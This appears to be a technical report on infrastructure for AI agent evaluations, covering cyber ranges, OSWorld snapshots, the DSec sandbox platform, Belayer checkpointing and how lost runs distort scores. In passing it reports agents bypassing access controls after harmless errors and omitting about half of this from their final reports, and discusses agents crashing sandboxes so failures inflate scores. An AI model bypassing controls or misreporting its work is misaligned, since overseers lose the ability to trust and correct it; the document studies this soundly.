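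Unintended routes are harder to rule out, because no test can try everything. The network is the easiest part to check. MITRE's 26 victims form 650 ordered pairs, of which 336 cross between the two domains. A program can try a direct connection for each pair. MITRE describes the domains as isolated from each other, so all 336 attempts between them should fail. For the other 314, the team can compare the results with a list of permitted connections.

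Connections out of the range need the same check. Some of MITRE's supporting machines, including one of the attackers' computers at 174.3.0.70, have addresses outside the blocks reserved for private networks. Inside the range, traffic to that address reaches MITRE's machine. If a route were missing and the range had internet access, the traffic could reach whoever owns the address on the real internet. A program should therefore try to reach the outside from every machine before any agent does.

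Another useful test is to repair one planted weakness in a copy and run the solution script again. If the script still succeeds, the range can be solved without that weakness. This test covers only the route in the script, and agents find others. Agents tested by Liu and colleagues discovered real vulnerabilities that were not part of the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, an AI image-generation program.

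Such discoveries will probably become more frequent as a range ages, because its software stays at the old version to preserve the planted weakness while researchers keep publishing new flaws in that version. The range gets easier even though its files don't change. Testers can look for this by reading the records of successful attempts and repeating the checks whenever a serious flaw becomes public.

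They also have to decide how to score an unexpected success. For web applications, Liu and colleagues give credit only if the agent attacked the location listed in the benchmark. This keeps scores comparable, but an agent gets no points for finding a previously unknown flaw, even though that may be stronger evidence of dangerous ability than finding the intended solution. Recording such successes separately preserves this evidence without changing the score.

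## OSWorld: desktop virtual machines restored from snapshots

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. Like the copied cyber ranges, it starts each attempt from a saved virtual machine. It has 369 tasks for Ubuntu, such as correcting a spreadsheet or deleting a website's cookies from Chrome, and 43 of them were adapted for Windows. In the first tests, people with basic computer skills completed 72.36 percent of the tasks and the best model 12.24 percent. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 86.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a repaired version of the benchmark.

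### One task from restore to score

Each task has a file that names a snapshot, the set-up steps and the check. In one task, the user wants to insert a picture at the cursor's position in a document. In simplified form, with invented names, its file might look like this:

```
{
  "snapshot": "office_desktop",
  "instruction": "Insert 1.png at my cursor",
  "config": [
    {"download": "report.docx"},
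    {"open": "report.docx"},
    {"run": "press('down', presses=8, interval=0.01)"}
  ],
  "evaluator": {
    "postconfig": "save the document",
    "result": "report.docx",
    "expected": "report_solution.docx",
    "func": "compare_documents"
  }
}
```

The harness uses the file as follows:

1. It restores the virtual machine from the snapshot.
2. It downloads the document, opens it in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down key eight times, which moves the cursor to the ninth line.
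3. It sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. The model replies with code such as `click(300, 540)`, and the harness executes it and takes another screenshot. This continues until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the first experiments).
4. It saves the document, so that the model's changes reach the disk.
5. It copies the document out of the virtual machine and compares it with the solution.

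Other checks read a program's settings, the browser's cookies or the list of windows and buttons on the screen. They examine the final state, so it doesn't matter whether the model used a menu or a keyboard shortcut. In 30 tasks, the user asks for something impossible, and the model has to recognise this.

Xie and colleagues could have avoided step 2 by saving a separate snapshot for every starting state. They decided against it because each snapshot would take up gigabytes, much of it unnecessary hardware state. At 4 GB each, snapshots of the tasks' 302 starting states would take up about 1.2 TB.

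The set-up steps can fail if they run too early. The eight key presses take less than a tenth of a second. If Writer is still loading, the cursor stays on the first line, and a model that follows the instruction correctly puts the picture in the wrong place. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that maintains the benchmark, reports in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that several tasks had such faults. The problem got worse on Amazon's cloud, where LibreOffice could take a minute to open because a new machine loads parts of its disk only when a program first reads them. The lab cut the disk image from 50 GB to 25 GB, adjusted the disk's speed and made the harness wait until each file had opened.

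### How a snapshot works

A virtual disk consists of numbered blocks. A snapshot makes the existing blocks read-only and sends all later writes to a separate layer. If $W$ is the set of blocks written since the snapshot, a read of block $i$ returns

$$\text{read}(i) = \begin{cases} \text{layer}(i) & \text{if } i \in W \\ \text{base}(i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To reset the disk, the harness deletes the layer and starts an empty one. Docker's layers work similarly, but with whole files instead of blocks. Several virtual machines on one server can share the same base. With a 25 GB base and half a gigabyte of new data per machine, 50 machines need 50 GB, whereas 50 full copies would need 1,250 GB. Yu and colleagues usually start machines this way and can run more than 2,000 at once.

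A machine restored from a disk-only snapshot has to boot and restart its programs. A snapshot that includes memory avoids this, but the disk and memory must come from the same moment. Otherwise, a database might have records in memory that don't match its files. The snapshot software therefore pauses the machine or coordinates the two in some other way. GPU memory has to be handled separately.

### Restoring compared with rebuilding

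Restoring a snapshot is usually faster because the software is already installed, although loading a saved disk also takes time, as the LibreOffice delay shows. Copies are easy to run in parallel. XLANG Lab runs up to 50 machines at once on Amazon's cloud, which cut a full evaluation from more than ten hours to less than one.

A specification is easier to inspect than a snapshot because its version history shows each change. Comparing two disk snapshots shows thousands of different blocks, many of them from logs and caches, but not the reasons for the changes. Whoever prepared the desktop may also have closed a welcome message or changed a setting without recording it. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by storing each image with a description that lists the operating system, the applications and their versions.

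Rebuilding a machine from a specification and restoring it from a snapshot also develop different problems over time. When Malka and colleagues repeated old Docker builds, many failed and most of the rest installed different package versions. A snapshot keeps its original versions, but its browser may become too old for some websites and its accounts may stop working. A team can combine the two methods, as with the cyber ranges, by building the machine once from a specification and then restoring copies of it.

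### What a restore can get wrong

A virtual machine that boots from a saved disk normally gets the current time from its host, but one that resumes from saved memory may continue from the time of the snapshot until a program corrects the clock. An old clock can make the browser reject a recently issued security certificate. It can also affect grading. If the user asks for a flight next Monday, the model calculates the date from the desktop clock, and a check that runs outside the virtual machine may calculate a different one.

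Correcting the clock doesn't restore expired logins. Websites recognise a logged-in user by a cookie, and the snapshot restores that cookie even if the website ended the session months ago. The model then gets a login page and has no password. This problem is easier to avoid if the website runs inside the test environment, because the harness can restore the browser and the website together or log in again during set-up.

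Two virtual machines that resume from the same memory snapshot start with their random number generators in the same state, so they may create the same session identifiers or encryption keys. Recent virtualisation software can signal to the operating system that it is running in a copy, and the Linux kernel then reseeds its generator. But a program that started its own generator before the snapshot may continue the old sequence. Even a snapshot without memory can duplicate keys and machine identifiers stored on the disk.

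Identical random values are useful for some tests. If a game places its obstacles at random, they let every model play the same level. But ten runs from that snapshot measure performance on only one level. A team that wants different levels can set a new seed after each restore and record it.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo changes outside the virtual machine. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that corrects a remote database and writes a local report on the changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but not the corrections, so the next attempt starts with a partly finished task.

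### Repairs in OSWorld-Verified

XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, 15 months after the original benchmark. The original developers had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing the benchmark, but users, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, still reported about 300 problems. One task can have several problems, so fewer than 300 of the 369 tasks may have been affected. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing the problems.

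The announcement groups the problems by cause but doesn't show how many came from changed websites, blocked access or faulty checks.

| Cause | Example | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed website | speedtest.net removed an export function that a task needed | Check the page's address instead of its internal structure |
| Blocked access | Budget.com began to ask visitors to prove that they were human | Use a proxy or a similar website |
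| Dates | Bookings were no longer available for the requested period | Extend the period from four months to eight or more |
| Unclear instruction | "Fill all blank cells" didn't specify a range | Clarify the request or accept several answers |
| Faulty check | A check required one particular spacing for the blank line between two paragraphs | Accept either spacing |
| Set-up | Keys were pressed before Writer had loaded | Wait for the file to open |

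A perfect snapshot would not have prevented the website problems, because the websites were outside it. Xie and colleagues had allowed for some changes. For a task about a researcher's citation count, for example, the check looks up the current number during grading. This works if the number changes, but not if the website's layout changes so that the check can no longer find it. XLANG Lab now marks tasks that are likely to change.

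The list of impossible tasks also had errors. One task asked for a background that the code editor VS Code didn't offer in its built-in settings, so the developers had marked the task impossible. Some models installed an extension that provided the background.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the checks rather than the tasks, to keep scores comparable over time. But a more lenient check can pass actions that previously failed. On the benchmark's website, *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab tells users of the latest version to compare their results with the new scores. Some users had also repaired their own copies, or changed tasks to get higher scores, without telling the developers. XLANG Lab now offers to run agents on its own platform so that published results come from the same set-up.

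### OSWorld 2.0: websites inside the test

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, replaces many live websites with copies that the testers control. It has 108 tasks and 31 such websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Most have invented names so that an agent doesn't go to the real site by mistake. The email service, for example, is called MailHub instead of Gmail.

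Each website's starting data, such as the emails in an inbox, is stored in a JSON text file. The harness loads the file before the run and reads the final data afterward to grade the result. Unlike a disk snapshot, this file is small enough for a person to read and compare with an earlier version. A cookie identifies each agent's data, so several agents can use one copy of a website without seeing each other's changes.

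In ten tasks, the environment also changes during the run. In one, a new email arrives while the agent is preparing an expense claim and changes what the agent should submit. Other tasks include a simulated user, a language model that answers questions from a fixed set of facts. These features make the tasks more realistic, but they add variation that restoring the desktop doesn't remove.

A language model also judges results that account for 11.53 percent of the total score. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the simulated user and the judge. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the same numbered release, with its virtual machine image, task files and websites, but used Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the judge, so the model helped to grade its own work. Anyone comparing these results needs to know which models acted as the simulated user and the judge, as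 well as which release the testers used.

The agent can still reach the open web, so live websites can affect a run. The tasks also take much longer than before, with a median of about 1.6 hours for a person. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps when it could take only one action per step. An error near the end of such a run can waste a lot of correct work, which is a reason to save the state along the way.

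### Returning to an earlier state during a run

Planarian, the system that Guo and colleagues built, gives an agent three operations:

- `snapshot` saves the files and running programs in its sandbox.
- `rollback` returns the sandbox to a saved state.
- `fork` starts a second sandbox from a saved state and leaves the first one running.

Planarian uses containers and briefly freezes their programs while it saves them. It stores only the parts of memory that have changed since the previous snapshot. With 8 GB of data in memory, this was 74 times faster than saving everything. For a remote database, Planarian sends the agent's requests through a proxy that records the old values before each change. A rollback reverses the changes, starting with the latest. The proxy rejects requests it can't reverse, and the method relies on nobody else changing the same data.

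Planarian doesn't roll back the conversation with the model, so the agent can learn from failed attempts. It tells the model which state was restored, because the conversation still describes files that may no longer exist.

In a Mario game with a limit of 100 steps, the agent scored 15 times as high with rollback as without any snapshots. In Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as high. A version that saved snapshots but didn't let the agent return to them scored higher than the version without snapshots but lower than the one with rollback. Saving may have changed the timing of the game, so rollback alone may not account for the 15-fold increase.

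CUA-Master uses rollback to collect training data. When an attempt fails, another model looks for the step where it went wrong. The system restores the last valid snapshot before that step, gives the agent a hint about the error and lets it continue. It keeps only the successful path. On tasks that combined 20 operations in three applications, the success rate was 56.9 percent with this method and 19.3 percent when the agent started again from the beginning under the same retry limit. On the hardest set, with 50 operations in eight applications, the rates were 18.7 percent and 0. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of rollback from that of the hints.

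### Why these scores need separate labels

Suppose a task has $m$ stages and an agent completes each with probability $q$, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task in one attempt is $q^m$. If it can start again until it has used $r$ attempts, the chance becomes

$$1-(1-q^m)^r.$$

If it can instead return to the start of the failed stage, and try each stage up to $r$ times, the chance is

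$$\big(1-(1-q)^r\big)^m.$$

If an agent has a 90 percent chance of passing each stage of a ten-stage task, it has a 35 percent chance of completing the task in one attempt. The same agent has a 72 percent chance if it gets three attempts from the beginning, and a 99 percent chance if it can roll back and try each stage up to three times.

The last formula also assumes that something detects every failure. In a game, the character's death makes the failure obvious. In CUA-Master, the model that writes the hints receives the result of the task's automatic check, which an agent in an ordinary benchmark run doesn't have. Outside a test, an agent also can't restore the recipient's computer after sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

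Rollback is still worth testing if the finished product will offer it. Testers should then report how many rollbacks they allowed, who or what chose when to use them, and whether the agent received information from the grader. They should also count the steps and costs of abandoned branches, and publish a score from runs without rollback for comparison with single-attempt results.

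## DSec and Belayer: replacing environments that fail

A sandbox can start with the right files and still fail during a run because its host loses power, its disk fills up or one of its services crashes. Operators of large websites use software that replaces broken machines automatically. This also works well for the services around an evaluation, but if a sandbox fails when an agent is halfway through a task, its replacement won't contain the work the agent had already done.

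### The control loop

Automatic replacement relies on a control loop, a program that repeatedly moves a system toward the state its operator has declared. iximiuz Labs' *Kubernetes the (Very) Hard Way* divides the loop into four steps: observe the current state, compare it with the desired state, act to close the gap, and repeat. Kubernetes' *Controllers* gives the example of a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room closer to the set temperature.

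Suppose an evaluation team wants three copies of a package mirror, a server from which the sandboxes download libraries. The main part of the Kubernetes file might look like this:

```
kind: Deployment
spec:
  replicas: 3
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
        - name: mirror
          image: mirror@sha256:<digest>
          livenessProbe:
            httpGet: {path: /health, port: 8080}
            periodSeconds: 10
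            failureThreshold: 3
```

If somebody deletes one of the three pods, a controller detects that only two remain and creates another, because the file specifies three. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that the controller creates the new pod, the API server stores its record, and the scheduler assigns it to a machine. The controller replaces a missing pod regardless of why it disappeared. Like `terraform apply`, it does nothing if the actual state already matches the file, but it runs continuously and doesn't need an engineer to start it each time.

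The last four lines define a health check. Every ten seconds, Kubernetes requests a page from the mirror, and after three failures in a row it restarts the container from its image.

Cloud providers offer the same loop for virtual machines. The operator specifies a template and a number of machines, and the provider keeps that many running. Google Cloud's autohealing feature recreates a machine from the template if it keeps failing its health check. Amazon's Auto Scaling groups terminate an unhealthy machine and start another. Both services let the operator set a waiting period for new machines, so that the loop doesn't repeatedly replace slow-booting machines before they are ready.

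### What a health check misses

A health check covers only what its author thought to test.

| Check | Faults it finds | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The machine answers on the network | Crashed or disconnected machine | Crashed database, full disk |
| The program is running | Crashed program | Program that has stopped responding |
| A web page loads | Program that has stopped responding | Wrong data, files from an earlier run |
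| A test user can log in and read a record | Most faults in that service | Wrong library version, unintended internet access |

The faults in the last row matter a great deal in an evaluation because they change the test without interrupting it. Finding them requires comparing the environment with its specification, for example by checking the image's digest or trying to reach an outside address.

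A check can also fail on a working sandbox. If an agent compiles a large program, the compiler may use all the processors and make the web server respond too slowly. Waiting for several failures in a row prevents some false alarms but delays the response to real faults. With the settings above, Kubernetes takes 20 to 30 seconds to act, during which an agent can keep sending commands to a broken environment.

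Automatic replacement is also a problem in cyber ranges, because the agent is supposed to damage the machines. If an agent breaks into a web server, installs a backdoor, and then accidentally crashes the server, a control loop would replace it with a clean copy and the agent would lose its access. Replacing a directory server could break the whole range, since the new one would have a different domain identifier and none of the passwords the other machines rely on. It is safer for the loop to report the fault and leave any replacement to the harness.

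### DSec: millions of sandboxes a day

In September 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the sandbox platform the company uses for evaluation and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Each attempt needs a sandbox and a grader, as an evaluation run does.

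DSec offers four types of sandbox:

| Type | How it runs the task | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| FnCall | In an existing container that many tasks share in turn | Short programs, compilation, tests of GPU code |
| Container | In a new container | Software repair, general use of tools |
| MicroVM | In a Firecracker microVM | Security tasks, operating a computer |
| Full virtual machine | In a complete operating system | Android, graphics |

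FnCall is fast because it doesn't create anything, but its cleanup after each task is only "best-effort". It therefore suits tasks that don't depend on earlier state, and gives a weaker guarantee of a clean start than a new container. The containers run inside larger virtual machines, so an agent that escapes its container still hasn't reached the physical server.

One installation has nearly 160 servers (nodes) with 30,000 processor cores and about 250 TB of memory. It creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, an average of 35 per second. The rate can exceed 5,000 per second because a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once. Up to about 380,000 sandboxes are open at the same time.

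This density is possible because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. About 90 percent of container and microVM sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5 percent of the processor capacity they request. Memory is tighter, with a share of about 660 MB per sandbox at the peak. The example request in the DSec report is for 4 GB, so the platform depends on most sandboxes using much less than they request.

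Crowding can also affect a test without causing a failure, for example when a game-playing task has a time limit for each move. In an experiment where time-sensitive tasks shared processors with other work, their delays rose by 45.2 percent without protection and by 17.3 percent with DSec's scheduling.

A node can hold 3,200 containers or more, so one broken node can end thousands of runs at once. DSec limits the damage by keeping different users' work on separate nodes, but it then can't pack the nodes as tightly.

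### Environments made from versioned layers

DSec builds an environment from three kinds of read-only layer: a base image with the operating system, a workspace with the task's code and libraries, and toolkits such as the program that runs the agent. In one week, its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, and the whole platform used 103 toolkits.

DeepSeek keeps workspaces and toolkits in separate layers, so it can correct a toolkit by rebuilding it once, without changing the task's files. If each workspace and its toolkits formed a single image, correcting one toolkit would mean rebuilding every image that contained it, possibly more than 100,000. Rebuilding can also bring in new versions of other packages, as happened with the SWE-bench images.

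To record such an environment, a team needs the version of every layer and the order of the layers. The order matters because, as in a Docker image, a file in a higher layer hides any file with the same path in a lower one. DSec puts toolkits above the workspace, so a toolkit could hide one of the task's files. Because layers are versioned separately, they can also be combined in ways that nobody has tested, such as a toolkit that needs a newer C library than an old base image provides.

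The layers' format lets a node use them without unpacking, and the node fetches file contents only when a program reads them. In sampled images, programs read between 4.2 and 13.3 percent of the data. Huang and colleagues compared loading on demand with downloading whole images for 8,192 containers on ten nodes. The complete job took about 35 minutes with loading on demand and over 60 minutes with full downloads.

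Loading on demand makes it faster to replace an environment, but the run then depends on the storage system until the run ends. A storage fault can first appear when the agent opens a particular program, whereas a full download usually reveals it before the agent starts. Similarly, LibreOffice opened slowly on OSWorld's new cloud machines.

### Choosing a healthy node

DSec chooses a node for each new sandbox as follows:

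1. A monitoring service called the watcher regularly checks the health and load of every node.
2. The placement engine rules out unhealthy nodes and those without the required hardware.
3. It picks a few of the remaining nodes at random and selects the least loaded of them.
4. A program on that node, the edge, checks its current capacity. If there isn't enough, it rejects the request and the engine tries another node.

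The random choice in step 3 keeps too many sandboxes from being sent to one node. The engine runs as several independent copies, and the watcher's information is always slightly out of date. If every copy chose the least loaded node, they could all send thousands of sandboxes to the same one before its reported load changed. Step 4 catches cases where the information was wrong.

Once a container or virtual machine is running, the edge keeps a communication channel open to a small program inside it. If the channel closes, the edge marks the sandbox as failed. This detects a crash but not a corrupted database, so the task still needs its own checks.

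The services that manage the cluster are easier to replace than the sandboxes. The watcher can rebuild its information by querying every node again, and each sandbox's identifier includes its node, so finding a sandbox doesn't require a central list. DeepSeek regularly resets these services and rebuilds them from their infrastructure code, which also tests them for drift.

The package mirrors and other shared services also have several copies. If one stops responding, the network sends requests to the others within seconds. Huang and colleagues explain that an outage can make agents fail tasks, which corrupts training rewards and evaluation results.

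### Keeping a run when the GPU job stops

DeepSeek often interrupts training jobs to give their GPUs to other work. In earlier versions of its system, the program that ran the agent was part of the GPU job. An interruption ended this program but left the sandbox running, so the agent's files survived.

To recover, the system went through a log of past commands and returned the recorded result of each completed command, because running it again might have changed the files. Since its V4.1 model, DeepSeek has kept the agent's program in a sandbox on DSec, with a separate container that manages it. Together they hold the complete state of the run, so a restarted GPU job only has to reconnect to them.

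Waiting sandboxes take up memory, so DSec pauses them. It freezes a container's processes and moves much of their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot that includes memory, then shuts down the virtual machine. The next request resumes the sandbox. If a run resumes after several hours, a login may have expired or a remote server may have closed its connection, as can also happen with OSWorld's snapshots.

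DeepSeek's published experiments measure loading, memory and processor use, but not this recovery method, so there are no figures for how often it succeeds. The method also protects against only one kind of failure, and if the node that holds the sandbox breaks, the preserved state may be lost. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, treat recovering state and supplying environments as separate problems, and list DSec as an example of supplying environments.

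### Why replacement during a run is harder

By its twentieth command, an agent may have edited six files, installed a library and started a test server. If its environment then fails, a replacement started from the original image will have none of these changes, though the agent's conversation still records them. If the harness continues that conversation in the replacement, the model will act as if its edits exist and may spend the rest of the run looking for them.

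Repeating the commands is also unreliable. As with Inspect's retries, a command can take effect twice, and the harness may have no record of whether the last command finished before the sandbox failed. Other commands depend on the time or a random number, so repeating them may give a different result.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, solve this problem for containers by saving everything the agent depends on at the same point. Their system, Belayer, treats the state after action $k$ as

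$$P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k),$$

where $L_k$ is the model's context (the conversation so far), $F_k$ is the files and $R_k$ is the running processes with their memory. All three must come from the same action, just as the disk and memory in a snapshot must come from the same moment. Otherwise, the conversation might mention a server that isn't running.

Common tools save only part of this state:

| Method | Context | Files | Processes |
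|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the conversation | Yes | No | No |
| Git commit | No | Some | No |
| Copy of the container's writable layer | No | Yes | No |
| CRIU, a program that saves Linux processes | No | No | Yes |
| Belayer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Belayer saves a checkpoint after an action finishes, while the model is generating its next reply. It freezes the container, copies the writable layer, uses CRIU to save the processes, and links both to the conversation. If either the copy or the process save fails, Belayer discards the new checkpoint and keeps the previous one.

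After a failure, Belayer creates a new container from the original image, restores the saved files, restarts the saved processes and restores the matching conversation. The model then generates its next action again, so it may choose a different command than it did before the failure, but that command will be consistent with the restored files.

### When to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints protect more work but can slow the run down. Belayer estimates the probability $p$ of a failure in the next step, the time $C$ needed to redo the work since the last checkpoint, and the delay $O$ that a new checkpoint would cause beyond the time spent waiting for the model anyway. It saves a checkpoint if

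$$pC \geq O.$$

If the chance of failure is 1 percent and a failure would erase five minutes of work, the expected loss is three seconds. A checkpoint is worthwhile if it delays the agent by no more than that on average.

In a test on solid-state disks with a 1 percent failure rate per step, this rule increased the total time by 2.1 percent compared with a run that had neither failures nor checkpoints. Saving after every action increased it by 12.5 percent. On slower hard disks, the increases were 21.6 and 276.7 percent. The caption for these results still contains the word "REDO", so Zhou and colleagues may revise them.

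### How much damage rare faults do

Zhou and colleagues also added faults to an existing training set-up with a probability of 0.5 percent. About 8.98 percent of the runs had a fault, and the model's validation scores changed visibly. If each step has an independent 0.5 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one fault in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-0.005)^n.$$

Setting this equal to 0.0898 gives

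$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.0898)}{\ln(1-0.005)} \approx 19,$$

so the affected share corresponds to runs of about 19 steps. At the same rate, 39 percent of 100-step runs would have a fault. For runs as long as Claude Opus 4.7's 318-step average on OSWorld 2.0, the figure would be 80 percent. A failure rate that hardly matters on a short benchmark can therefore make a long one unusable.

A fault doesn't always end the run. In one case, Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error, and the model received it as ordinary command output. The model mistook it for a memory problem in the task, changed its next action in response, and didn't find the real bug. A harness that checked only for crashed runs would count this run as a normal attempt.

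In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) simulated harmless errors, such as missing files and inaccessible web pages, in 2,000 runs. In 1,297 of them (64.9 percent), the agent did something unsafe, such as bypassing access controls. The agents left about half of this behaviour out of their final reports.

### How well Belayer recovers

Zhou and colleagues report that Belayer recovers from environment failures 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as their baseline, which restarts the run. In a test with a 1 percent chance of failure per step, restarting increased the total time for a batch by 48.7 percent on average, while Belayer increased it by 1.5 percent. Restarts add so much time because training waits for the slowest runs in each batch. Belayer can also replace a failed model server quickly by reusing data in its GPU memory.

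The researchers tested whether Belayer recovered the correct state by stopping containers at random moments during scripted actions, such as renaming files and changing values in memory. In all 593 trials that interrupted an active container, the final files and processes matched those from an undisturbed run. Belayer restored a checkpoint in 530 of these trials and started again in the other 63, where the failure came before the first checkpoint was ready.

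There were no errors in 593 independent trials, so the true error rate is probably below about 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The trials used only three sequences of six actions and did not involve a model. They are good evidence that Belayer restores the kinds of state tested, but weaker evidence that it can restore programs with more complicated processes.

The method works only for Linux containers with Docker, and it doesn't cover remote services, shared folders or open connections to other machines. It would need considerable changes for a Windows desktop or a cyber range. The method also requires the harness to detect the failure. If the model has already received a misleading error as normal output, a later checkpoint will save that error too.

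### How lost runs change the score

Most harnesses can't resume a run this way, so they need a rule for scoring lost runs. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, infrastructure failures end the runs on 6 tasks, and the agent solves 60 of the other 94.

| Treatment of the 6 lost runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60.0% |
| Drop them | 60 / 94 | 63.8% |
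| Retry them, if 20% succeed | (60 + 1.2) / 100 | 61.2% (expected) |

Counting the six as failures assumes that the agent would have solved none of them. Dropping them assumes that it would have solved 63.8 percent of them, the same share as for the rest. The second assumption is often too optimistic, because long tasks give the infrastructure more time to fail and also tend to be harder.

Environment failures can change a benchmark score substantially. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take 10 steps and the agent solves 90 percent of them, while the other half take 100 steps and it solves 30 percent. The agent's true score is 60 percent. If the environment has a 0.5 percent chance of failing at each step, about 5 percent of the short runs and 39 percent of the long ones would be interrupted. Dropping those runs would raise the expected score to 66.7 percent, and counting them as unsolved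 would lower it to 51.9 percent.

Retrying the lost runs gives the right average in this example because every attempt at a task takes the same number of steps. In practice, an agent may solve a task quickly or work for a long time and fail. If it solves a task in 20 steps half the time and gives up after 100 steps the other half, the unsuccessful attempts are more likely to hit a fault. A harness that retries until one attempt finishes will then make the agent appear to succeed about 60 percent of the time instead of 50.

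Resuming from the last completed action avoids this bias, provided that the model's choice of action doesn't affect the chance of a fault. The harness then continues a long attempt instead of replacing it with one that may be shorter.

### When the agent causes the failure

All these corrections become less reliable if the agent's own actions break the sandbox, because a crash then lowers the agent's score less than a wrong answer would. Suppose an agent solves a task in 50 percent of attempts, gives a wrong answer in 20 percent, and crashes the sandbox by filling its memory in 30 percent. If the harness classifies the crashes as infrastructure failures and drops them, the success rate rises from 50 to 71.4 percent. One retry after a crash gives 65 percent, and unlimited retries give 71.4 percent again.

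Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, had to separate the two kinds of failure when they trained a model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. They call their rule fault quarantine:

| What happened | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote an endless loop and reached a limit | Score 0 |
| The agent's own program used up its memory | Score 0 |
| The agent damaged only the state of its own run | Score 0 |
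| Another run used up the memory they shared | Exclude |
| The server process crashed or stopped responding | Exclude, if the server attributes the fault to itself |
| Damage spread from one run to another | Exclude |

They exclude lost runs before calculating any rewards. The training method compares each attempt with the average of up to 32 attempts at the same task, so counting a lost run as a failure would also distort the rewards for the others. For example, if 8 of 32 attempts succeed and 4 are lost, the average is 8/28, or 28.6 percent, when the lost runs are excluded, and 25 percent when they count as failures.

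The rule depends on the server correctly identifying whether the agent caused a failure, and Pu and colleagues describe its method for doing so as a heuristic. Attributing an agent's crash to the server makes the results look too good, and the opposite mistake makes them look too bad. An agent that can run any code can cause almost every failure the infrastructure can, so a perfect rule may not exist.

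Pu and colleagues also didn't record how many runs they excluded. They suggest repeating the training with every excluded run scored as a failure, which would give an upper limit on the effect, but they haven't done this.

Together, the server improvements seem to have raised scores substantially. Undetected damage to the environments had held similar training runs to around 47 percent, and comparable runs reached 73 to 74 percent after the improvements. Besides quarantine, the improvements included memory limits, better isolation and automatic replacement of unhealthy server processes, so the gain doesn't show how much quarantine contributed. The gain also reflects better training, not just fairer scoring of the same model.

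In a later test on SWE-bench Verified, the researchers couldn't obtain the images for 5 of the 500 tasks and scored all five as failures. This lowers the result by at most one percentage point, and readers can calculate the range because the number of affected tasks is public.

An evaluation team can do the same by publishing how many runs each model lost and why. In the benchmark of 100 tasks, the score would be between 60 and 66 percent, depending on how many of the six lost tasks the agent would have solved. The team can also use the counts to investigate whether the models are causing the failures. Suppose one model loses 2 of 100 runs and another loses 12 on the same cluster. If both were equally likely to lose a run, and the failures were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 percent of the time. The team should still check whether the 12 lost runs were all on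 the same node before blaming the second model.

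## Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment: how resource limits change scores

A model can fail runs even on a healthy cluster if its sandbox has too little memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment in which the same Claude model attempted the same tasks under six resource settings. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest setting.

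### What a Terminal-Bench task contains

Terminal-Bench tests agents on work at a command line, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. Anthropic used version 2.0, which has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a Docker environment, tests that check the result, and a reference solution. Harbor's *Overview*, part of the documentation for the framework that runs the benchmark, shows how these parts fit into one folder:

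```
instruction.md            what the agent has to do
task.toml                 resources and time limits
environment/Dockerfile    the starting environment
solution/solve.sh         the reference solution
tests/test.sh             the tests
```

After the agent's attempt, the test script writes a score to a file. The part of `task.toml` that matters here might look like this:

```
[agent]
timeout_sec = 1800.0

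[environment]
cpus = 1
memory_mb = 2048
storage_mb = 10240
```

The recommended resources for this task are one processor, 2 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space, and the agent has 30 minutes. If the reference solution runs within these limits, the task is solvable. But an agent may choose another valid approach that needs more memory.

### Guaranteed and maximum resources

For each resource, Kubernetes has a request (the reserved amount) and a limit (the maximum). Kubernetes uses the requests to decide which machine has room for a container, according to its *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*.

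A container that reaches its CPU limit slows down. If it exceeds its memory limit, the kernel may kill one of its processes. If that is the main process, the whole container stops. Otherwise, perhaps only the agent's latest command fails, and the agent can try something else.

A Terminal-Bench task file gives a single memory figure, which Anthropic's Kubernetes setup originally used as both the request and the limit. If a file specifies only a limit, Kubernetes normally uses it as the request too. The Kubernetes file for the attacker and victim in the section on Inspect also sets the two equal, at 512 MiB for the attacker. A container configured this way is guaranteed that amount of memory but can't exceed it, even briefly.

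Coding agents use memory very unevenly. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured memory use every second during 144 runs of software-repair tasks without resource limits. The agent program itself used about 185 MB, but test suites and package installations often raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for one or two seconds. In the most extreme case, a task on the medical imaging library pydicom, memory averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, or 15.4 times the average. A 2 GB limit could have ended that run, even though memory use stayed below 2 GB almost the whole time.

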